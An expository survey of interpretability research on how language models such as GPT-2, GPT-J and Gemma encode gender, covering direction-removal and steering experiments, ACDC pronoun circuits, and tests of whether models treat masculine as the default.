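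The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. The classifier's direction separated the sexes more cleanly, while RLACE's showed large differences between them. The author first credited RLACE with the cleaner separation, but corrected this after finding a mistake in the plots. The author later accepted Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation of why removing a classifier's direction removes so little gender information.

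Ravfogel commented that the result had also surprised the developers of the two methods. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but for classification it isn't, because the direction that predicts gender best isn't the one whose removal hides it best. Another commenter observed that when one boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and borderline sentences determine which one the classifier learns.

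Other comments offered explanations for why GPT-2's behaviour had changed so little, including redundancy. A model may represent several things associated with being a woman, such as wearing a dress or having long hair, and removing one may not matter when the rest still make "she" more likely. GPT-2's training could have encouraged this because it used dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero, so a model that stores gender in several places loses less of that information. The author got similar results with GPT-Neo-125M, a small model that was probably trained without dropout. Dropout therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason, though redundancy could have other causes.

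The same commenter thought accuracy was too coarse a measure and recommended comparing the scores for "he" and "she". The commenter also proposed reflecting the direction instead of removing it. The author's measure is based on the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities. A score of 1 is the strongest possible preference for the expected pronoun, 0 is no preference, and a negative score is a preference for the other pronoun. The last column shows the effect of doubling the activation's distance from the median.

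| Direction | Unchanged | Removed | Reflected | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the classifier | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| From RLACE | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.29 | 0.83 |

Removal along either direction left a clear preference for the expected pronoun. Reflection along the RLACE direction reversed that preference, which damage to the model alone would be unlikely to do. Given a sentence insulting someone called Ezra, GPT-2 used "he" in all three continuations before the edit, in two of three after removal and in none after reflection.

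Some of the effect was probably damage, however. Doubling along the RLACE direction slightly weakened the preference, when it should have strengthened it. The RLACE edit also changed all three sample continuations of a story about unicorns, where gender should play no part, while the classifier edit changed one. The scores come from the sentences that the author used to find the directions, so they may overstate how well the edits work on new text.

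### How redundancy hides an effect

A toy model shows why removing and reflecting a gender direction can give such different impressions. Suppose the model stores gender equally in two coordinates, v₁ and v₂, and computes the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" as v₁ + v₂. Mary is at (2, 2), Susan at (1, 1), John at (−2, −2) and David at (−1, −1).

| Change | Mary | Susan | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
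| None | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Remove v₁ | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Reflect v₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflect the diagonal | −4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Removing v₁ halves every logit difference, but the model still chooses the expected pronoun for all four names. A researcher who only counted correct pronouns would conclude that the model doesn't use v₁, even though v₁ supplies half of the evidence. A new probe would still classify every name correctly by using v₂. Reflecting v₁ makes it cancel v₂, so the model has no preference between the pronouns. Only reflecting the diagonal, which contains both copies, reverses the pronouns.

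Unchanged pronouns after removing a direction are therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The logit difference would have shown the effect. In a real model, though, later layers may respond to the loss of one copy by relying more on the other, so even the logit difference could stay close to its old value.

### Swapping values along a direction

Removal asks what happens without any gender information along d. A later post on the Alignment Forum asks whether d carries all the gender information that matters for the output. Its author, Fabien, then at SaferAI, an organisation that audits language models, used pairs of texts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If v_her and v_his are the activations at the same place in the two runs, the experiment replaces v_his with

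v_his − (v_his · d)d + (v_her · d)d

This is activation patching restricted to one direction. Everything except the position along d still comes from the "his" text. If d holds all the relevant gender information, the model should give the same output as for the "her" text. Both positions come from ordinary runs, so the method doesn't require choosing a neutral position.

The model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers and about 6 billion parameters. Fabien looked for directions using simple prompts in which "She took" should lead to "her" and "He took" to "his", then tested them on other sentences. Directions from ordinary probes failed, doing almost as badly as the difference between GPT-J's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE worked fairly well, even on harder prompts, such as ones where "Her favorite color is" should lead to "pink" and "His favorite color is" to "blue". It also worked to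 some extent on French sentences, although the training prompts were all in English.

Fabien also used the swap to find a direction. The method, Causal Direction Extraction, starts from some d, measures how far the model's output after the swap is from the output it should have, and adjusts d by gradient descent to reduce the gap. It compares whole probability distributions over the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, so d has to account for more than the two pronouns. Its directions did slightly better than RLACE's on the swaps and also generalised to French. Fabien later played down the comparison, because RLACE was so slow that it was hard to test thoroughly and its results varied between runs.

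A direction that carried much more than gender would also pass the swap test, because the test doesn't penalise extra information. Fabien therefore ran the same directions on questions about politics and simple facts as a control. A direction might also work only on sentences that resemble the test set. If the two texts differ in more than gender, a good gender direction may fail because it doesn't carry the other differences. The best direction changed gradually through the network, so a direction from one layer could be a poor choice at another.

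Two later experiments made Fabien less enthusiastic about Causal Direction Extraction. The method worked much less well when the training pairs came from ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped automatically, while removing the difference between the means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard gender-bias tests. A direction that controls "her" and "his" after simple prompts may therefore be only part of what produces stereotyped answers.

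### Writing gender in

The forum post *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space* instead adds gender to GPT-J's treatment of a name. It builds on ROME, a method for changing the facts a model gives. ROME searches for an output of one MLP layer, at the position of the subject (such as "Eiffel Tower"), that would make the model continue with a chosen false answer (such as "Rome"). It then edits that layer's weights to produce that output.

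The author took 500 feminine and 500 masculine names, put each into a prompt of the form "Name: Ben. Gender:", and used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it gave the opposite gender. For each edit, subtracting the old MLP output from the new one gives a vector of about 4,000 numbers. A linear classifier trained on 70 per cent of these vectors correctly classified all of the other 30 per cent as feminine-to-masculine or masculine-to-feminine edits.

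The classifier's 100 per cent accuracy on unseen names shows that the edits change the answer in similar ways. But the classifier was tested only on edits, so its accuracy doesn't show that one vector can replace them all. The author therefore constructed the vector that the classifier would label feminine-to-masculine with the highest confidence, keeping every coordinate between −1 and 1. For a linear classifier, this vector has 1 wherever the classifier's weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative.

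Adding this vector changed GPT-J's answer for the name Ani from "Female" to "Male" and left David as "Male". Subtracting it changed David to "Female". The vector had the intended effect on every name the author tried except Sabrina, which the author could not explain. Since David's answer changed only when the vector was subtracted, the edit didn't just change answers at random. The rest of the text, including ages and birthplaces, also changed, but this may have been chance because the author had not fixed the random seed. The model also stated a gender rather than choosing a pronoun.

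Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, worked with eight chat and instruction-following models of 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. Their prompts ask for the gender in a sentence, and the score for each prompt is

s = P(feminine words) − P(masculine words)

where the feminine words include "female", "she" and "woman". They treated a prompt as feminine if s was above 0.05, masculine if it was below −0.05 and neutral otherwise. For each layer they subtracted the average neutral activation, averaged 800 feminine and 800 masculine activations with more weight on prompts with stronger scores, and took the difference. No one has to label the prompts, because the model's own answers do that. For comparison, they also computed a plain difference of means.

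They then changed the activations at one layer and at every token position:

v′ = v + λ(v · d)d

With λ = −1 this is removal, and with λ = −2 it is reflection. The table shows the effect of removal on four of the eight models. The bias score is the root mean square of s, so a score of 0 means no preference for either gender on any prompt.

| Model | Correlation of v · d with s | Bias score before | After, plain difference | After, weighted difference |
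|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Removing the gender direction lowered the score in all eight models. The correlation alone doesn't predict by how much. Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1 both have a correlation of 0.98, but Mistral-Nemo lost nearly all of its preference, while Llama-3.1 lost only about half.

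The "bias" score s also measures lexical gender, because many of the test sentences contained words like "woman". For those sentences, a large s is correct. A score near 0 therefore means that the model's output no longer reflects lexical gender either, so the result doesn't isolate stereotypes.

The chosen layers were mostly late, including layer 37 of 40 in three of the models. A vector from so close to the output might represent the answer the model is about to give, "female", rather than the gender of the person in the sentence. To test whether the vector worked on another task, Cyberey and colleagues applied it in Qwen-1.8B to sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The sentences' positions along the vector correlated with the model's pronoun preference at 0.82, but nearly all were on the feminine side of zero, even when the model preferred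 "he". Removing the vector therefore corrected masculine preferences too little.

The neutral point is again the problem. When the researchers subtracted the average activation of a third of the new sentences, λ = −1.5 brought more of the preferences close to 0, and λ = −2 produced a mirror image of the original preferences. In questions about people's jobs, where only a first name hinted at gender, the edit also narrowed most of the largest gaps between feminine and masculine names, including those for "nurse" and "software engineer". The vector must therefore affect more than the answer to a direct question about gender, at least in this small model.

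### Control is not reliance

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a change along d, but not that names normally produce such a change. Suppose a model has two coordinates, g and s, and its logit difference is 2g + 2s. Feminine names have g = 1, masculine names have g = −1, and s is 0 for every name. Adding −2 to s changes Mary's logit difference from 2 to −2, so the model writes "he". Removing s changes nothing, because it was already 0, so the model doesn't use s to tell Mary from John even though changing s can change the pronoun.

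Every language model has a direction of this kind at its last layer. Apart from the final rescaling step, the logit difference is h · (u_she − u_he), where h is the last activation and u_she and u_he are the output vectors for the pronouns. Adding α(u_she − u_he) to h raises the logit difference by α times the squared length of u_she − u_he. This would work after any text, even in a model that had never learned to connect "Mary" with "she". In GPT-J, Fabien found that the same direction worked for simple gender tests at the last layer but failed in the middle of the network, where the model represents gender along other directions.

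The size of a change also matters. If names normally lie between −2 and 2 along d, adding 20 may push the model into a state that no text would produce, and its response in that state is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary sentences. Comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length helps to rule out general disruption, but the state may still be one that no text would produce.

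By this standard, the ROME experiment shows control. Its vector was built from edits optimised to change GPT-J's answer, so it was likely to change the answer too. The experiment doesn't establish whether unedited names differ along the same vector. Cyberey and colleagues come closer to showing use, because removal and reflection alter differences that the prompts produced, and the model's preferences changed accordingly. Fabien's swaps go further in one respect, because they take the new value along d from another ordinary text, so it is a value the model produces without intervention.

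## The path from a name to a pronoun in GPT-2

Changing a gender direction in one layer can show that the information there affects the pronoun, but not how the information got there or which components use it next. To find out, researchers have to trace the information through the model one connection at a time. In 2023 a small group did this for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

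### How ACDC finds a circuit

The group used an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate work that researchers had been doing by hand.

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace what one head contributes to the input of the layer 7 MLP and leave the other contributions alone. Every other component still receives that head's normal output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. The queries and keys set the attention weights, and the values supply what the head copies.

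The replacement values come from a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original but lacks the feature under study. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Take one edge into the current node and replace its value with the one from the corrupted run.
3. If the model's predictions get worse by less than a threshold τ, leave the corrupted value in place. Otherwise restore the original.
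4. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move to the next node towards the input.

The edges that still carry their original values at the end form the circuit. To measure how much worse the predictions get, ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities p and the reduced model's probabilities q:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q), summed over all tokens

Suppose the full model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2. Corrupting one edge changes these to 0.78 and 0.22, so D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.78) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.22), or about 0.001. With τ = 0.05, ACDC removes the edge. Corrupting a second edge along with the first changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which raises D to about 0.092. The increase exceeds 0.05, so ACDC keeps the second edge. Because the threshold applies to each removal separately, many small increases in D can add up to a large one.

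In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On two small transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly with the usual corrupted prompts but recovered the right circuits when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. On a task about completing Python documentation, using zeros gave far worse results than using corrupted prompts.

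ACDC also misses backups. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny model in which two heads, with outputs x and y, feed an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU changes negative numbers to 0. When x and y are both 1, the result is 1. Setting x to 0 still gives 1, so ACDC removes that edge. Setting y to 0 as well gives 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from y. The circuit then contains one head, although the model treats both alike, and which one it contains depends on the order of the search. If GPT-2 had two such routes for gender, ACDC could report only one of them.

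### Three steps from "Sarah" to "she"

In the hackathon project *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, Mathwin, Corlouer, Kran, Barez and Nanda (2023) applied ACDC to tag questions. Their prompts were sentences like "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which GPT-2 should continue with "she". Corrupted prompts like "That person is a really nice person, isn't" had the same number of tokens but no name.

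Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit that ACDC found from 100 such prompts with τ = 0.05. They split most of the graph by token position, so the circuit shows where in the sentence each component acts. Layer and head numbers start at 0, so head 4.3 is the fourth head in the fifth layer, and MLP 7 is the MLP in the eighth layer.

| Position | Main components | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarah" | Head 0.4, MLP 0, then MLPs 3 and 5 | Process the name |
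| "is" | Heads 4.3 and 6.0, then MLP 7 | Copy information from "Sarah" and transform it |
| "'t" (the last token) | Heads 9.7 and 10.9, MLPs 10 and 11 | Copy information from "is" and favour a pronoun |

At the name, head 0.4 attends mainly to the name itself, so it mostly applies its matrix to the name's vector rather than moving information between positions. MLP 0 and the later MLPs then process the result. Conmy and colleagues think MLPs 3 and 5 must be identifying the gender, because they have several connections in the circuit at that position. This evidence is indirect, since a connection can matter without carrying information about gender.

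Heads 4.3 and 6.0 then attend from "is" back to "Sarah" and copy information forward. Most of the circuit's connections at "is" lead into MLP 7, which has more incoming connections than any other node. Finally, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend from the last token to "is" and bring the information to where the model predicts the next word. MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output, which is the effect of what they themselves add to the residual stream.

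The gender information therefore travels in two steps, from the name to "is" and then from "is" to the end of the sentence. The word "is" does not indicate gender and appears in every prompt, so a method that only scores the input words would probably miss its role. Conmy and colleagues connect this role with a pattern that later research called summarisation, in which a model collects information about earlier text at an intermediate token.

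Mathwin and colleagues checked the result in two ways that don't depend on the reduced model ACDC produces. First, they looked at the attention weights in ordinary runs of the whole model and found that the heads attended where the circuit implied. Second, they used path patching, which replaces a signal along one chain of connections and leaves the other chains intact. This supported the route through "is".

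Some of the connections probably do more to locate the name than to convey its gender. MLPs at "Sarah" affect the keys of heads 4.3 and 6.0 as well as their values, so they help determine where those heads attend. Unlike "So Sarah", "That person" has neither a name nor a gender. The search could therefore keep an edge that only marked "Sarah" as a name, because without it the later heads might attend to the wrong word.

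### Why the MLPs matter more here

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small relies mainly on attention. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The circuit it describes consists of 28 attention heads in seven main classes. Conmy and colleagues found that MLPs play a larger part in the pronoun circuit than in the indirect object circuit.

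A likely reason is that "Mary" is already in the text, so the heads at the end of the circuit can copy it once the model has identified which name to repeat. In the pronoun task, "she" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to convert a name into a signal that favours a pronoun. An attention head could do part of this, but its matrix applies the same linear map to every name. MLP neurons can respond to particular names or groups of names, which helps when names of the same gender have little else in common.

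### The circuit across training and model size

Mathwin and colleagues studied one finished model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed pronoun circuits through the training of the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model. Tigges and Hanna's team searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 70 prompts like "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

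ACDC would have been too slow to run on so many snapshots, so the researchers used EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of all edges from gradients. They looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80 per cent. Their corrupted prompts contained a name of the other gender instead of "That person", so edges mattered mainly if they helped the model choose between "he" and "she", not if they only detected the presence of a name.

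All the models with more than 70 million parameters learned the task at about the same rate. MLPs again did most of the computation, so this isn't unique to the 2023 circuit in GPT-2. Larger models tended to have more components in their pronoun circuits. The correlation was 0.6, the weakest among the study's four tasks.

The components in the pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training, after the model had learned the task. Tigges and colleagues argue that the underlying algorithm can stay the same while its components change, but their evidence comes from indirect object identification. In one Pythia model, an attention head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance remained stable. They did not run the same analysis on pronouns, so the pronoun algorithm may have changed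 along with its components.

Head numbers such as 9.7 therefore apply only to one trained network. A description of the steps, such as "copy the name's gender to the verb, then to the last token", could carry over to other models. Tigges and colleagues' pronoun results don't show whether Pythia follows those steps.

### Directions inside the heads

A head can do several jobs at once, so its presence in a circuit doesn't reveal which part of its output matters. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, returned to GPT-2 small and divided each head and MLP into smaller parts. They used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix M into a sum of simple operations. For an input x,

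x · M = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ) vₖ

Each term reads the input's position along one direction, uₖ, multiplies it by a fixed strength, σₖ, and writes the result along another direction, vₖ. The uₖ are at right angles to each other, as are the vₖ.

To find out which terms matter, the researchers gave each one a weight between 0 and 1. A term with weight 1 uses the original prompt, one with weight 0 uses a corrupted prompt, and values in between mix the two. The exception is in the matrices that set attention weights, where a weight of 0 removes the term. The researchers trained the weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many weights as possible towards 0. On tag questions, they could discard about 97 per cent of the directions. Accuracy on prompts outside the training set fell from 77 to 75 per cent, and the reduced model made the same prediction as the full one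 86 per cent of the time.

Some of the remaining directions favour gendered words. The table gives the average reading x · u after masculine and feminine prompts, and σ times the gap between these averages.

| Head | Words that the direction favours | σ | Reading, "he" prompts | Reading, "she" prompts | Gap × σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | "his", "he", "himself" | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 |
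| 10.9 | "her", "she", "herself" | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 |
| 11.8 | "his", "him", "he" | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.6 |
| 11.7 | "herself", "her", "hers" | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 |

Heads 9.7 and 10.9 are the same two late heads that ACDC had found. The two studies used the same model and nearly the same sentences but different search methods, so their agreement makes it less likely that either head is an artifact of one method.

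The direction in head 11.7 has by far the largest σ and strongly favours feminine words, but the training gave it a weight of almost zero. It writes about the same amount whether the prompt is about David or Mary, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. Amplifying it would presumably still make "she" more likely, so this is probably a case where a direction can control the pronoun without the model relying on it.

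### Why the pronouns flip only with amplification

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the gendered directions by replacing each one's reading on a masculine prompt with its average over feminine prompts, and vice versa. They added the resulting change to the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer. They also tried multiplying this change by 2, 5 or more. The logit difference is the expected pronoun's logit minus the other's, and a flip is a switch from the expected pronoun to the other.

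| Multiplier | Logit difference, "he" prompts | Flips to "she" | Logit difference, "she" prompts | Flips to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

These interventions need amplification to flip the pronouns with the perfect accuracy that the paper reports. Without it, the swap flipped the pronoun for most masculine prompts but hardly any feminine ones. At a multiplier of 20, the logit differences are about 15 times their normal size, far outside the range of ordinary text, so the first row after the baseline is the most informative.

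That row also looks oddly lopsided, since the logit difference fell by 3.63 for "he" prompts and by 1.83 for "she" prompts. The swap exchanges the same two averages in both directions, so it should move both kinds of prompt by about the same amount.

The rest of the table suggests that a constant shift towards "she", separate from the effect of the swap, explains this. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 lowers the logit difference by a further 2.72 for "he" prompts and 2.74 for "she" prompts, so the swap itself has nearly the same effect on both. Extending this trend back to a multiplier of 0, where nothing should change, leaves a shift of about 0.9 towards "she" in both groups. The same shift appears when the researchers swap only the masculine or only the feminine directions. It probably comes from how they recalculated the logits after the edit.

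With the constant removed, an unamplified swap shifts the preference between pronouns by about 2.7. A complete exchange of gender would require a shift of 5.37, from a preference of 2.53 for "he" to one of 2.84 for "she". These directions therefore account for about half of the difference between masculine and feminine prompts, and swapping them leaves the model with almost no preference between the two pronouns. On this reading, the amplification makes up for gender information that reaches the output in other ways.

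MLPs 10 and 11 are an obvious place to look for the other half, because they had the largest direct effect in the 2023 circuit. The swap changes only what the heads write directly to the output, and it happens after the last layer, so those MLPs have already processed the original readings. Making the same swap inside the heads, then running the later layers on the result, would show whether the MLPs get their gender information from the same directions.

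### Whether the circuit is the only one

ACDC removes edges until removing more would noticeably hurt the model's performance on the task. Another search could remove different edges and find a circuit that works equally well. To look for such alternatives, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit and then searched again with a penalty for each edge already used.

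For indirect object identification in GPT-2, researchers found two circuits that both gave the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. The researchers went on to find 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and they could remove any one of those edges and still find another good circuit.

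Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task, so it shouldn't be called *the* mechanism. They think these mechanisms coexist while the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which become active only when a researcher disables the usual heads.

Two details make that last claim less certain. The circuits shared 96 edges despite the penalty, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of the same sizes. And when the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, it chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still there. The shared edges may be crucial, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. In either case, the two circuits don't act as independent backups in the intact model.

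The testing method also matters. Chen and colleagues set all other connections to zero, whereas ACDC usually gives them values from a corrupted prompt. Zeroing 96 per cent of a model's connections puts it in a very unusual state, where a flexible search over 32,000 edges might assemble a working circuit that plays little part in normal runs. The researchers report that methods using corrupted prompts have the same problem, so zeroing can't be the whole explanation.

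Conmy and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting by scrambling a model's weights so that it could no longer do the task, then searching it for circuits that imitate the original model. If the search succeeds, the circuits it finds are artefacts of the search, much as a probe's success on random labels comes from memorising them. ACDC and the two other methods they tested did worse on the scrambled models, as they should.

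### Whether the circuit survives a change of prompt

Equally reasonable choices by researchers can also produce different circuits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, review evidence that the choice of corrupted prompt affects which components a search finds, and that circuits from one sentence template don't always work on paraphrases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that circuits are sensitive to paraphrases, as well as to adding or removing a few examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different templates give systematically different circuits even for indirect object identification.

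*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from one model and one task under many combinations of such choices, and found that they varied less than random circuits. On its measure of instability, circuits of a fixed size scored 0.27, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.42. The circuits therefore contain real information about the model, but a single circuit doesn't reliably show which components every reasonable search would find.

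Zhang and colleagues propose a way to search for circuits without corrupted prompts. They compute how the model's error would change with each weight and average this over several paraphrases of each example, which should mostly cancel out effects specific to one wording. They then look for patterns that the examples share. Across 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model, this method did about as well as or better than gradient methods that rely on corrupted prompts. For indirect object identification, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. However, they still used corrupted activations to score the results. Agreement with the known circuit is also weaker evidence if many other circuits work too.

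Despite these findings, a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on prompts outside the search data can do the task, even if other circuits can too. Tigges and colleagues' circuits contain at most 5 per cent of a model's edges and still have to recover 80 per cent of its performance, which few random selections of edges would manage. This limits the problem of accidental circuits, but it doesn't show which of several good circuits contributes most in an ordinary run, because all of them would pass the same tests.

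A good score also doesn't show that the components are specific to gender. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of heads and MLPs stay fairly constant across examples of a task, but removing them harms other tasks just as much. MLP 0 and head 0.4 could easily be general-purpose components that GPT-2 needs to process any name, or any word. A circuit of individual neurons is more specific to its task, but few of the same neurons appear from one example to the next.

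The best evidence for the pronoun circuit is therefore the path-patching results and attention weights that Mathwin and colleagues measured in the whole model. They would hold even if someone found other circuits that produce "she". They show that some, but not necessarily all, of the information from the name reaches the pronoun through "is".

It is unclear how far this extends beyond tag questions. In every prompt, "is" comes right after the name, only one person is mentioned, and "isn't" repeats the verb, which may be why the late heads attend to "is". "Sarah walked because" also leads to "she" but contains no "is", so the model must use a different intermediate position there, if it uses one at all. A useful test would measure the faithfulness of the edges found with tag questions on sentences like this one.

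Using "That person" as the corrupted prompt could also skew the circuit. If GPT-2 tends to continue that prompt with "he", corrupting an edge after "Dave" may hardly change the prediction, while corrupting the same edge after "Sarah" removes information that led the model to predict "she". The circuit would then mostly describe how the model arrives at "she", even if half the names were masculine.

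## Whether models treat masculine as the default

Under the default hypothesis, a model writes "he" for any person unless a feminine signal overrides it. Under the symmetric hypothesis, the model represents masculine and feminine in the same way, and each signal makes the matching pronoun more likely. A tendency to write "he" after "That person" would fit the default hypothesis.

### What happens when one signal is missing

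Suppose a model computes its preference for "she" over "he" as

logit difference = c + f − m

where c is a constant, f is the push from a feminine signal and m is the push from a masculine one. All three versions in the table give 2 for Mary ("she") and −2 for John ("he") in ordinary runs. They differ only when a researcher changes one of the signals.

| Version | c | f for Mary | m for John | Mary, f removed | John, m removed | John, m reversed |
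|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Default | −2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mixed | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the symmetric version, removing either signal leaves the model with no preference. In the default version, the model calls Mary "he" once her feminine signal is removed, while John has no masculine signal to remove. The mixed version has a masculine signal, but it produces the same pronouns as the default version after each removal. Counting changed pronouns can therefore show that a model leans towards "he", but not whether it also has a masculine signal. A prompt without any gender information measures c directly.

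### An early result from a recurrent model

The idea of a masculine default in language models is older than most work on transformers. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM, a type of network that reads one word at a time and carries earlier text forward in a memory vector. They used contextual decomposition, which splits each of the network's vectors into a part β that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. The final scores then split in the same way:

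scores = Dβ + Dγ + b

D is the output matrix, and b contains the output intercepts, one constant for each word in the vocabulary. The network's gates, which control what enters and leaves its memory, also have intercepts.

The difficult step is dividing the result of a curved function between its inputs. For example, tanh(1 + 0.5) is 0.905, but tanh(1) and tanh(0.5) add up to 1.224. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. The first input adds 0.762 when it comes first and 0.443 when it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.602. The second gets 0.303, and the two shares add up to 0.905.

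Jumelet and colleagues applied this to sentences like "The father likes the woman, because", with 500 sentences for each combination of genders. They also ran a version with stereotyped job titles. The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she".

| Subject and object | Gendered nouns: whole model | Gendered nouns: subject's part plus output intercepts | Gendered nouns: subject's part alone | Job titles: whole model |
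|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, masculine | 100% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Masculine, feminine | 58.6% | 100% | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| Feminine, masculine | 37.0% | 29.2% | 0.6% | 88.8% |
| Feminine, feminine | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.8% | 84.6% |

When both people were women, the subject's own part nearly always favoured "she", but adding the output intercepts (7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she") reversed this in most sentences. The gate intercepts also favoured "he" in at least 92 per cent of the sentences with gendered nouns. Giving both people stereotypically feminine jobs was usually not enough to produce "she".

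This fits either the default or the mixed version of the toy model. Masculine subjects seem to push towards "he" even without the output intercepts, which would favour the mixed version. But the method attributes to each word some of the gate intercepts at its position, so part of that push may be the default itself.

The decomposition's results also depend on how it orders the inputs. In a related experiment on singular and plural verbs, Jumelet and colleagues removed the intercepts' influence and measured how often the model still chose a singular verb after a singular subject. In the simplest sentences, it did so 69.7 per cent of the time when they averaged over all orders, but 7.7 per cent when the intercept always came first, as in the original method. They report that their conclusions held either way. The study remains useful mainly as the origin of the hypothesis, because transformers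 have no memory gates and could handle gender differently.

### Gender features in Gemma-2-2B

In 2025 a LessWrong post, *Micro-experiment*, informally tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer transformer. It built an attribution graph for each of two prompts, "John was a young" and "Mary was a young", which the model completes with nouns like "man" and "woman".

An attribution graph describes how a model arrives at one prediction. Its main nodes are features, which are patterns that a separately trained network has learned to find in the model's activations. One feature might respond to words about women. The weight on each connection estimates how much one feature directly adds to another, or to the score of an output word. Error nodes represent whatever the features don't capture.

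Among features that raised the output by at least 1.0, gender features supplied 73.8 per cent of the activation for "woman" but only 28.8 per cent for "man". In absolute terms, they added 2.4 times as much to "woman" as to "man". Much of the rest came from features related to "young" or to people in general.

The author then steered the features, and a strength of −0.1 on the group of female features was enough to change "woman" to "man". Strengths of −0.5 and −1 on the male features did not produce a female noun. The post doesn't define these strengths precisely, so −0.1 could mean a slight reduction, or it could mean multiplying each activation by −0.1, which would remove the whole signal. Either way, the female features needed much less suppression. If −1 reverses the male features, then under the symmetric version of the toy model John should become "she", or in this case "woman".

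This is suggestive, but it comes from one name of each gender and one phrase. "Young man" is a common expression, so the word "young" may favour "man", whereas "is nice, isn't" would not favour "he" in the same way. The author also decided which features counted as gender-related, and a feature specific to the name "John" could carry masculine information without looking like a gender feature. Steering also had at least one strange effect, as strengthening the male features made the model call John "a young, energetic cat".

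### Tests in other transformers

In a small transformer studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a feminine signal also seems to make a masculine pronoun less likely. The paper splits each weight matrix into simple read-and-write pieces, as Ahmad and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One piece of the layer 3 attention output contributes most to this prediction, and it appears to carry the information that "princess" is female. Removing it makes "his" the most likely next word. The default hypothesis predicts this result, but a full test would also remove the corresponding piece after "The prince lost".

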